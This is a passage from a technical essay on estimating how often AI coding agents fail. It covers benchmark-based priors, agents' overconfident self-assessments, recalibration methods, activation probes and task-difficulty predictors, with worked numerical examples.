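A company that has just started using an agent has no record of its own, so a public benchmark may be the only source of a failure rate. Benchmarks also have many more tasks than a company's own record, so chance affects the measured rate less. If an agent fails 20% of 500 tasks, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 11 points for 50 tasks.

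But differences in the code and the grading often cause more error than chance does. In the comparisons described earlier, agents scored 5 to 16 points lower on private code than on public code, and about 24 points lower under human review than under automatic grading. Fifty carefully checked in-house tasks may therefore give a better estimate than 500 benchmark tasks.

An agent's record can differ even between similar teams. Over the same ten months, the Copilot agent's merge rate ranged from 64.8% to 79.7% across seven related Microsoft projects. A reviewer who uses another team's failure rate should treat it like a benchmark score.

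She can use either as the broad class in the pooling formula and give it little weight. Suppose a benchmark suggests a failure rate of 20%, and she gives it the weight of ten tasks. After five in-house tasks without a failure, her estimate is 13%. After 50 tasks with three failures, it is 8%, and the benchmark has little effect on it.

### When the agent changes

Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about an agent may stop being valid when the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, and they recommend retesting whatever the change affects.

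Microsoft's experience suggests that changes outside the model can greatly affect how often an agent's work is merged. When the Copilot agent started work on .NET, it could not download the packages it needed to build the code, and nobody had written instructions for it. The merge rate for its pull requests was 38.1% before the team began fixing these problems and 69% afterwards. The first figure is based on at most 24 pull requests, and the model and the choice of tasks also changed over the following months, so better preparation may not explain the whole increase.

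New models can make an old record too pessimistic. The agent in the earlier example, with a time horizon of ten hours, fails about 28% of two-hour tasks. If its successor has a horizon of 20 hours and the same slope, it will fail about 20%. At the recent pace of improvement, the horizon doubles in less than four months. However, people may give better agents harder work, so their failure rate may not fall. From November 2025 to March 2026, the monthly merge rate in Microsoft's project stayed between 69% and 72%, although Microsoft reports that newer models had noticeably improved the agent's output.

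There is no established rate for discounting old cases, so a reviewer has to choose how much weight to give them. Suppose an agent's old version failed 3 of 50 tasks and its new version has failed 2 of 10. With a uniform prior, counting the old cases in full gives an estimated failure rate of about 10%, counting each as a fifth of a new case gives about 16%, and ignoring them gives 25%.

Rerunning old tasks on the new version can help the reviewer decide how much weight to give the old record. If the new version does about as well, she can give that record most of the weight it had before. But a small rerun will catch only large declines. A version that fails 20% of such tasks has about a 1% chance of passing 20 chosen at random, while one that fails 10% has about a 12% chance.

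A different method suits gradual changes, such as frequent small edits to the instructions. The reviewer can halve the weight of each case every three months, for example, and then adjust that period to whatever would have best predicted her past results. Discounting older cases makes the estimate more current but limits how precise it can become. At ten tasks a month, a record that loses half its weight every three months never counts for more than about 48 new tasks.

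## How far can an agent's own confidence be trusted?

A reviewer can ask an agent how likely its work is to be right. This stated confidence takes almost no effort to get and needs no record of past tasks. But agents usually state probabilities that are too high, and in many tests their answers separate good work from bad only slightly better than chance. Reviewers can use a record of earlier answers to correct the inflated probabilities, but this doesn't make the answers any better at separating good work from bad.

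The meaning of an agent's stated confidence depends on when the reviewer asks for it. Before the work, the agent can judge only the task, so its answer is a forecast of how hard the task will be. During the work it can also judge its progress, and afterwards it can inspect the result.

Stated confidence also differs from signals inside the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. It also computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce each token. A model can assign a probability near 100% to the next word in a false sentence, so someone has to work out how these signals relate to success before using them to estimate the chance that the refund code works.

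### Asking before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how timing affects a confidence estimate. Agents using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A second copy of the same model, which could read files but not run the tests, estimated the chance of success at each stage. Before the work, it saw the task and the code. During the work, it saw the agent's first 25%, 50% and 75% of steps, and afterwards it saw the finished change.

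The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets. In the last column, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

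Every average confidence estimate was far above the actual success rate. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed work were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful work were below 30%. A reviewer who skipped all work with a stated confidence of 70% or higher would therefore miss most of the failures.

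For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Even the best of these rankings would help a reviewer only a little more than ranking one-hour and four-hour tasks by length, which had an AUROC of 0.60 in the earlier example.

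Seeing the finished work does not help, Kaddour and colleagues suggest, because a plausible change distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the model first gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. After seeing a sensible-looking change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

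The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked. Between the first and last checks, the average dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Opus 4.5. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and the two averages stayed within five percentage points of each other. For Opus 4.5, the drop was slightly larger in successful runs. A fall in confidence during a run is therefore a poor reason to stop it.

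Asking several models did not make the estimates reliable either. Kaddour and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. By that measure, the forecasts the three models made before starting work agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Several models may be confident because they share the same bias.

### Asking for bugs

Telling the models to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. In one task, from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the estimated chance that a one-line change was right was 85% with the ordinary check. The bug search found that a later function would leave out the new field, and its estimate was 25%; the change did fail. The bug search cost an average of $0.52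 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary check.

A prompt like this can lower every estimate by the same amount, which improves calibration when the model is overconfident but doesn't help find the failures. It can also lower the estimates for faulty work more than those for sound work, which improves the ranking as well.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-search prompt lowered estimates by 11 points for successful work and 12 points for failed work, so it did little more than lower them all by a similar amount. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Estimates fell more for failed work than for successful work with Gemini 3 Pro (18 points against 5) and Opus 4.5 (16 against 8), but those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The study scored only the probabilities, so the lists of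 suspected bugs may still be worth the money to a reviewer who reads them.

### Better calibration without better ranking

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives a more favourable picture of recent models. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100, with the full history of the run still available to it.

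Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Opus 4.5 was notably well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only consistently underconfident model. Discrimination generally improved in newer models on τ-bench, but it did not improve noticeably on GAIA and got worse in some of the latest models.

An agent can learn its average success rate without learning which tasks it will fail. For example, an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, meaning its confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

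Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to predict on τ-bench because the agent has a limited set of actions and the simulated customer's replies may reveal a mistake. On the open web, an agent may have no sign that a page it relied on was wrong. But predictions on τ-bench improved from a poor starting point. When the researchers kept only the most confident runs, accuracy for most models rose no more than it would have by chance. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did modestly better.

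### Why the two studies can both be right

Opus 4.5 was among the best-calibrated models on GAIA, yet it overestimated its success rate by 34 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro. A model's calibration therefore depends on the tasks it is given. An agent whose confidence estimates change little as tasks get harder will look calibrated on one benchmark and overconfident on another. For example, an average estimate of 61% would be about right where the agent succeeds 61% of the time, but far too high where it succeeds 27% of the time.

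The two studies also differed in which agent they used to judge the work. The Princeton study used the agent that had done the work, which could recall which searches had failed and which steps it had skipped. Kaddour and colleagues used a fresh copy that saw only the task, the code and the finished change. Neither study tried both methods on the same tasks, so we can't tell from them how much the difference matters.

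Wrong answer keys can make an agent look overconfident when it isn't. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and states 80% confidence on each. If the answer keys for 30 randomly chosen tasks reject correct work, the agent will lose credit for about 24 successes. Its measured success rate will be about 56%, so it will appear overconfident by about 24 points.

Faulty keys also make the ranking look worse. Suppose the agent had ranked its tasks perfectly, stating 90% for every task it got right and 50% for every task it got wrong. The key would count 24 of the correct answers as failures, and the measured AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.73, counting ties as half.

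τ-bench provides a real example. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26. When they compared the two sets, removing the faulty tasks improved the measured predictability of almost every agent, and calibration improved most.

The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because they used SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. If that share applies to their sample, and the agents solved every broken task correctly but failed its tests, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%. All three are still below the average estimates made after the work, although the gap for Opus 4.5 shrinks to four points. The correction needed is probably much smaller, because the agents must have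 got some of the broken tasks wrong, and some faulty tests accept incomplete fixes.

### Confidence late in a run

On long tasks, an agent's confidence may not fall as fast as its chance of success. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked agents at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. They tested two models on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, with up to six steps per question. They tested two smaller models on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, with up to 50 steps per task.

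All four models were overconfident late in their runs. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence estimates were 12 points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Many of the runs that lasted that long were going badly, and the model did not lower its estimates enough. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step on HotpotQA.

These results are compatible with the falling confidence in the coding study. Kaddour and colleagues measured each run at a fixed share of its length, so every task counted equally at each check. Lin and colleagues counted steps, so runs that succeeded quickly were no longer included at later steps. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also measured long runs by their share of completion and found both patterns. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded.

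Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' stated confidence with a formula that used only the step number. In ALFWorld, the formula had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, compared with 0.53 for the model's stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so higher confidence usually meant a worse chance of success. But on HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did. Reviewers therefore need to test whether asking the agent adds anything on their own tasks.

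A complicated confidence score may also be less informative than it seems. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked GPT-5.1 for its confidence at each step in ALFWorld and multiplied the answers together. The product had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. But replacing the model's answers with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, because the product mostly reflected how many steps the agent had taken.

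### One number or two

Low confidence can mean that the task is difficult or that the instructions are incomplete, and the remedies differ. Matsnev therefore asked agents to rate separately how well the request specified the goal. An agent had to ask for clarification if its uncertainty about the request was 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The test used five models and two sets of tasks, and half of the tasks had a detail removed.

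The separate rating led GPT-5.1 to ask for clarification on 48% of incomplete household tasks, up from 26%, and to make fewer unnecessary requests. In online shopping, GPT-5.1 still asked about only one in ten incomplete tasks, while another model, GLM-4.7, asked about 83%. A reviewer could use the second question to find tasks with missing details, but a low rating is weak evidence that the instructions are complete.

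Asking an agent extra questions about its confidence may also lower its success rate. Across all models and benchmarks, agents that gave a single confidence rating succeeded at 28.6% of tasks, compared with 27.0% for agents that also rated the request and could see all their earlier ratings. Matsnev argues that the questions use up effort that would otherwise go into the task, although a difference this small could be chance. Asking only after the agent has delivered its work avoids the problem.

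### Correcting stated confidence with a record

Recalibration uses past outcomes to correct new estimates. In an invented example, an agent stated its confidence when it handed over each of 200 tasks, and careful checks later showed which tasks contained a material error.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| 85% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
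| 70% | 40 | 18 | 45% |

The correction replaces each probability the agent states with the success rate of past tasks for which it stated the same probability. When the agent next states 95%, the reviewer uses 84%. On this record, the correction lowers the average estimate from 87% to the actual success rate of 72% and the calibration error from 0.15 to zero. The Brier score improves from 0.205 to 0.180.

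The correction leaves the AUROC at 0.69 because it keeps the tasks in the same order. *Last Step Matters* points out that any correction that preserves the order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Suppose a new queue has ten tasks at 95% confidence, six at 85% and four at 70%. The agent's own numbers imply 2.6 failures among the twenty, while the corrected numbers imply 5.6. If the reviewer has time to check five, she should choose the four at 70% and one at 85%, whichever numbers she uses. Based on the corrected numbers, she can expect to find 2.5 failures, compared with 1.4 if she picked five at random. She should also expect about three failures among the fifteen she leaves, rather than the one or so implied by the agent's numbers, and might decide to check more.

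Small groups make the correction uncertain. For the 40 tasks at 70%, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 31% to 60%. Platt scaling uses a short record more efficiently by fitting one smooth curve to all the outcomes:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

where s is the stated confidence, and a and b are the values that best fit the record. If stated confidence has little to do with success, b will be close to zero and every task will get nearly the same probability.

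Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01 in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The model's original estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates were probably close to the average success rate of 35%. The calibration error would probably be larger on new tasks, since a success rate measured on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

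Lin and colleagues obtained the same result with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. On HotpotQA, it reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.125 to 0.028, while the AUROC hardly changed, at 0.59. Llama-3.1-8B tended to be more confident on steps that failed, and because the curve could not reverse that order, it gave nearly every step about an 11% probability of success, the average across steps. This reduced the calibration error from 0.65 to less than 0.001, but the probabilities were useless for choosing which steps to check.

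A useful correction may not need many labelled runs. With 25 runs of Qwen2.5-32B, the corrected estimates were better calibrated than the originals in about three-quarters of trials, and with 200 they almost always were. The correction on HotpotQA combined all the steps and left the overconfidence late in runs almost unchanged, so a reviewer should always ask for the agent's confidence at the same point, such as hand-over. A new model may also need its own labelled runs. On GAIA, a correction learned from an overconfident model would have lowered Opus 4.7's estimates, which were already too low.

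Correcting the agent's confidence separately for each kind of task can change how tasks rank by risk. If an agent that reports 90% confidence is right 85% of the time on invoices but 60% of the time on refund code, an invoice task at 85% confidence may be safer than a refund task at 90%. The ranking improves because the correction uses the kind of task and its base rate, not because of the agent's confidence.

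### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Developers can also try to improve the ranking by training the model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating a probability close to the eventual outcome. The main part of the reward was

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated probability, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. This makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.43.

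Training the model in ALFWorld with each of four versions of the reward reduced its calibration error across all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without lowering its success rate. Much of that improvement came from learning the base rate, so ordinary recalibration could have achieved much the same. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

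Training also improved the ranking, which recalibration can't do. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. A control model, rewarded only for giving its confidence in the right format, reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to 56–66%.

Hathidara then separated two skills that one AUROC can combine: predicting which tasks are likely to fail, and predicting which attempts at the same task are likely to fail. The gain in ALFWorld was in the first skill, which seems to be the one a reviewer with one attempt at each of twenty tasks needs. Its practical value was small. Choosing the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 35% to 36%, the same as with the untrained model.

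Training mainly helped the model recognise difficult tasks sooner. The AUROC at the first step, before the model had seen the result of any action, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. This could help someone decide whether to delegate a task, but it would be less help to a reviewer who already has the finished work. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training also helped the model tell good attempts from bad ones early on. These results come from small models in simulated environments, with one training run for each reward, so they show that such training can work but not how well it would work on a leading agent.

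### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also predict a model's success from its activations before it writes anything. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, recorded activations at the end of each question and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict which questions the model would get right. They tested it on mathematics and programming questions, not on agents working over many steps.

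For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on three sets of maths problems when the model used little reasoning. A classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.68. With the most reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so some of the information may still be there in a form that is harder to read.

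The same study found that probes of a model's activations predict how hard people find a problem better than they predict how likely the model is to solve it. On contest problems with difficulty scores based on students' results, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. The two kinds of difficulty diverged further as the model reasoned more. Such a signal could therefore partly duplicate a reviewer's own estimate of how long a task would take a person.

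An agent's success also depends on what it finds after it starts, such as an out-of-date file or a failing tool, and activations recorded beforehand can't reflect that. Probes can instead read activations during the run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that probes used this way gave a far more reliable signal than the agent's own words. In *Claim Laundering* (2026), they raised AUROC by 0.16 to 0.24 for detecting whether a step had actually taken effect.

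Token probabilities are simpler to use but can mislead when the model changes. Before Hathidara's training on recorded runs, a measure of the model's certainty about each token predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did in all three environments. After the training, the token measure's AUROC was 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, so greater certainty about the tokens went with a higher chance of failure.

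Most reviewers cannot use these internal signals. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) notes that the most capable agents run on closed models whose developers do not give customers access to token probabilities or activations. Rabanser and colleagues relied on stated confidence for the same reason. A company that runs an open-weight model could train a probe on its own tasks, but it would need the same record of checked outcomes that recalibration requires.

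## How accurately can a trained model predict failure from the task or the run?

Researchers have trained statistical models to predict an agent's failures from the task alone or from the trace, the step-by-step record of a run. The best models rank tasks by risk much better than chance. They do worse on kinds of work that were missing from their training data, and some rely on information that a reviewer never has. They are also poor at identifying which of several attempts at the same task failed, especially when the agent is strong.

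### Item response theory

Predictions from the task usually start with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It places the ability of agents and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. In its simplest version,

P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose an agent has an ability of 1.2, the refund code has a difficulty of 0.2 and the reply to the regulator has a difficulty of 2.2. The agent's chance of success is σ(1), or 73%, on the code and σ(−1), or 27%, on the letter. A new model with an ability of 2.2 would succeed 88% and 50% of the time.

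Software estimates ability and difficulty from a table of which agents solved which tasks, so a task that only the strongest agents solve gets a high difficulty. METR's horizon curve has the same form but uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty.

The difficulty score reflects anything that made agents fail, including a test that rejects correct work. The simple version also assumes that every agent finds the same tasks hard, so it can't describe an agent that is better than another at refund code but worse at letters.

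The method can't score a task that no agent has attempted, which is a more basic problem for a reviewer. Researchers therefore train a second model to predict difficulty from features of the task.

### Predicting difficulty from a task's features

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of each task in four coding benchmarks from public results, then fits a linear model to predict that difficulty from the task's description, code, tests and reference solution. A language model grades each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easy the result is to verify. The paper also uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text.

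The table shows the AUROC on tasks left out of the fitting. In the first column, the prediction for every task is the agent's average success rate. The last column is an upper bound because its model was fitted to all the results, including the ones it predicts.

| Benchmark | Agent's average | Task features | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
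| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

A reviewer could not match the results in the middle column, because she has no reference solution and usually no hidden tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was 0.786 with the problem statement alone. When the language model's grades were the only features, removing only the reference solution lowered the AUROC from 0.845 to 0.833. A reviewer who has the problem statement and the code would therefore probably get an AUROC between 0.786 and 0.833. Removing the solution had a larger effect on GSO, where the AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.728.

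Part of what the hidden tests add may not matter to her anyway, since some of them reject good work.

Her own tasks are also more like a new benchmark than like unseen tasks from an old one. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on a fourth, the best AUROC was 0.696 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 using the model's average success rate. They call such predictions a coarse first estimate, and they tested them only across different kinds of coding.

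Sometimes every agent fails a task that looks easy. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 traces from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 12 such tasks. Each needed a change of ten lines or fewer in a single file, and human annotators had expected it to take less than an hour. The fixes did not differ significantly in size from those for 25 similar tasks that every agent solved.

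The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but in ten they misjudged where the change belonged or how far it should reach. For example, the charting library matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent changed four files that control the display, but the real fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. Some of the 12 may have been unfair rather than hard, given how many flawed tasks OpenAI found in its audit of this benchmark. Either way, a feature such as the expected size of the change would not have flagged them.

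### When the agent is new

Ge and colleagues also treated an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, this method predicted the results of unseen model-scaffold pairs with an AUROC of 0.930, close to the upper bound of 0.949, when the model and the scaffold had each appeared in other pairs.

Which tasks an agent can do seems to depend more on the model than on the scaffold. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds had the same outcome on 93% of tasks. Independent results with the same success rates would have matched on about 67%. A reviewer who changes only the scaffold can therefore keep using her old record to judge which tasks are risky, though she may have to measure the overall failure rate again. With an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreement between scaffolds was only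 71%.

A few results are enough to roughly estimate a new agent's ability if the difficulty of the tasks is already known. After about ten randomly chosen tasks, the average error was 0.79 in log-odds, which would turn a true success rate of 50% into an estimate of 31% or 69%. The predicted sum of the two abilities was about as accurate before the agent had attempted any tasks.

### High AUROC from useless difficulty scores

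An AUROC like those above can be high even if the difficulty estimates are worthless, as Krsteski and Meyer proved. The prediction for each run is the agent's ability minus the task's predicted difficulty, so

AUROC = P(ability₁ − difficulty₁ > ability₂ − difficulty₂)

where 1 is a randomly chosen success and 2 is a randomly chosen failure. If every task gets the same difficulty score, the difficulties cancel out and leave P(ability₁ > ability₂). Successes come mostly from strong agents and failures mostly from weak ones, so the result is above 0.5.

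A predictor can reach an AUROC of 0.80 using only which agent did each run, with no information about the tasks. Suppose a strong agent solves eight of ten tasks and a weak one solves two of the same ten. The predictor gives all the strong agent's runs one score and all the weak agent's runs a lower one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 64 pairs, the success belongs to the strong agent and the failure to the weak one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In another 32, both runs belong to the same agent and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (64 + 16) / 100 = 0.80.

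Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised that to 0.806, even though this still treats all tasks in the same benchmark as equally difficult.

A reviewer who uses only one agent can't use differences between agents to predict which tasks will fail. The agent's average success rate is the same for every task, so its AUROC is 0.5. The features Ge and colleagues tested would probably have an AUROC below 0.841 on her tasks.

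Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well predicted difficulty ranked tasks within each benchmark, using a rank correlation where 1 means the order is exactly right and 0 means there is no relationship. Their full set of features reached 0.399 on benchmarks represented in the training data and 0.225 on new ones. The length of the task's text alone reached 0.086 and 0.101, respectively.

In a similar test, the model picked the harder of two tasks 68% of the time within known benchmarks and 60% of the time on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely across the new benchmarks, so a company can't assume such a ranking will work on its own tasks until it has compared some predictions with outcomes.

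A wrong prediction can point to a problem with the task. Agents solved one Django task only 9% of the time, although the model had predicted average difficulty. OpenAI had flagged that task for missing information in an audit. Agents solved another task 72% of the time, more often than predicted, and OpenAI had discussed it in the same audit as an example of contamination. These are two selected cases, but if an agent repeatedly fails at work that a predictor rates as easy, it would be sensible to check the instructions for missing information.

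### General scales for what a task demands

A single difficulty score doesn't show why a task is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a system that instead rates each task on 18 scales. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more and measures one demand of the task, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding of other people's beliefs. A language model assigns each level using written rubrics with worked examples.

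Two of the scales cover risks discussed earlier. Atypicality measures how unlikely it is that a model's training data included something similar to the task. Volume measures how much material the task contains, such as the number of invoices to reconcile.

An AI model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much like a time horizon. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand is too high. Using separate scales can describe a model that is good at code and bad at letters, which the simplest form of item response theory can't.

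Zhou and colleagues scored the demand levels of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models on them. For each model, they trained a predictor on the demand levels and compared it with two predictors that used only the question text. The table shows each predictor's average AUROC.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
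| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

These figures are more relevant to a reviewer than those from studies that pool many agents, because each predictor covers one model. The predictors based on demand levels were also well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. Those based on embeddings had apparently learned to recognise particular benchmarks, since they did no better than chance on new ones.

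Microsoft's article about ADeLe reports that the system predicts whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71% of all the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right that often.

The main weakness for a reviewer is that nearly all the questions required a single answer, and few involved acting over many steps. Prediction was also harder for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Someone who keeps a record of an agent's work could still score each task on a few of the scales, since Zhou and colleagues found that six predicted almost as well as all 18.

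### Hard tasks and failed attempts

A predictor can be good at recognising hard tasks without being able to tell which runs of a given task fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two Django tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%, without looking at the run has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because all ten runs get the same score.

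The problem grows with the number of tasks. In large sets of repeated runs, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate an ordinary AUROC involve different tasks or different models. The researchers therefore calculated a second AUROC using only pairs of a success and a failure by the same model on the same task.

By that measure, early predictions were close to chance. In the first few steps, the researchers' own predictors, published monitoring systems and probes that read the model's activations mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In runs by three Llama models, the AUROC rose from 0.52 after two steps to 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it was still about 0.50 after twenty.

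Failures were generally harder to predict for stronger models. In a set of 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models also differed in ways other than strength, but if the trend holds, a method that worked on last year's agent may not work on a newer, stronger one.

These results are a good reason to let a run continue even when an early monitor predicts failure. In simulations with a fixed budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked much better. An agent limited to 2 million tokens for 500 coding tasks solved about 167 when it started with the tasks another model had found easiest relative to the tokens they used, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn.

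A reviewer with one finished trace for each of twenty tasks needs to know which tasks were hard for the agent more than she needs to tell attempts at the same task apart. The closest test to her situation used EarlyEval, a published monitoring system, on 6,306 tasks attempted by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Its best AUROC across tasks was 0.72 before the agent started and 0.77 after the run ended. Suppose six of her twenty tasks contain a material error and she can check five. Choosing at random, she would find 1.5 of the six on average. If the scores for good and bad work follow bell curves of equal width, she would find about 2.7 using the scores from before the run and 3.0 using those from after it, so most of the benefit is available before the agent starts.

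A finished trace adds even less if the same agent has attempted the same task before. In the set with 17 models, the failure rate in other attempts predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.894. Adding the full trace raised the AUROC to 0.923 but did not improve the Brier score. The trace alone had an AUROC of only 0.726.

The trace matters most when an agent solves a task on some runs and fails on others, but such tasks may be a minority. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent solved 77 tasks every time, never solved 28, and had mixed results on the other 45. About 58% of failed runs came from the 28 tasks it never solved, so a perfect predictor of those tasks would have caught more than half the failures without using any traces.

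### Long runs and early edits

The simplest feature of a finished trace is its length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding traces were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for all 19 of their agents. But the pattern reversed when they compared different agents on the same task, with agents that solved it taking 44.0 steps on average and those that failed taking 39.6.

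The two results are compatible. Every agent takes more steps on harder tasks, which it is also more likely to fail. But on any given task, more capable agents tend to do more work. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that length alone should not be used to detect failure.

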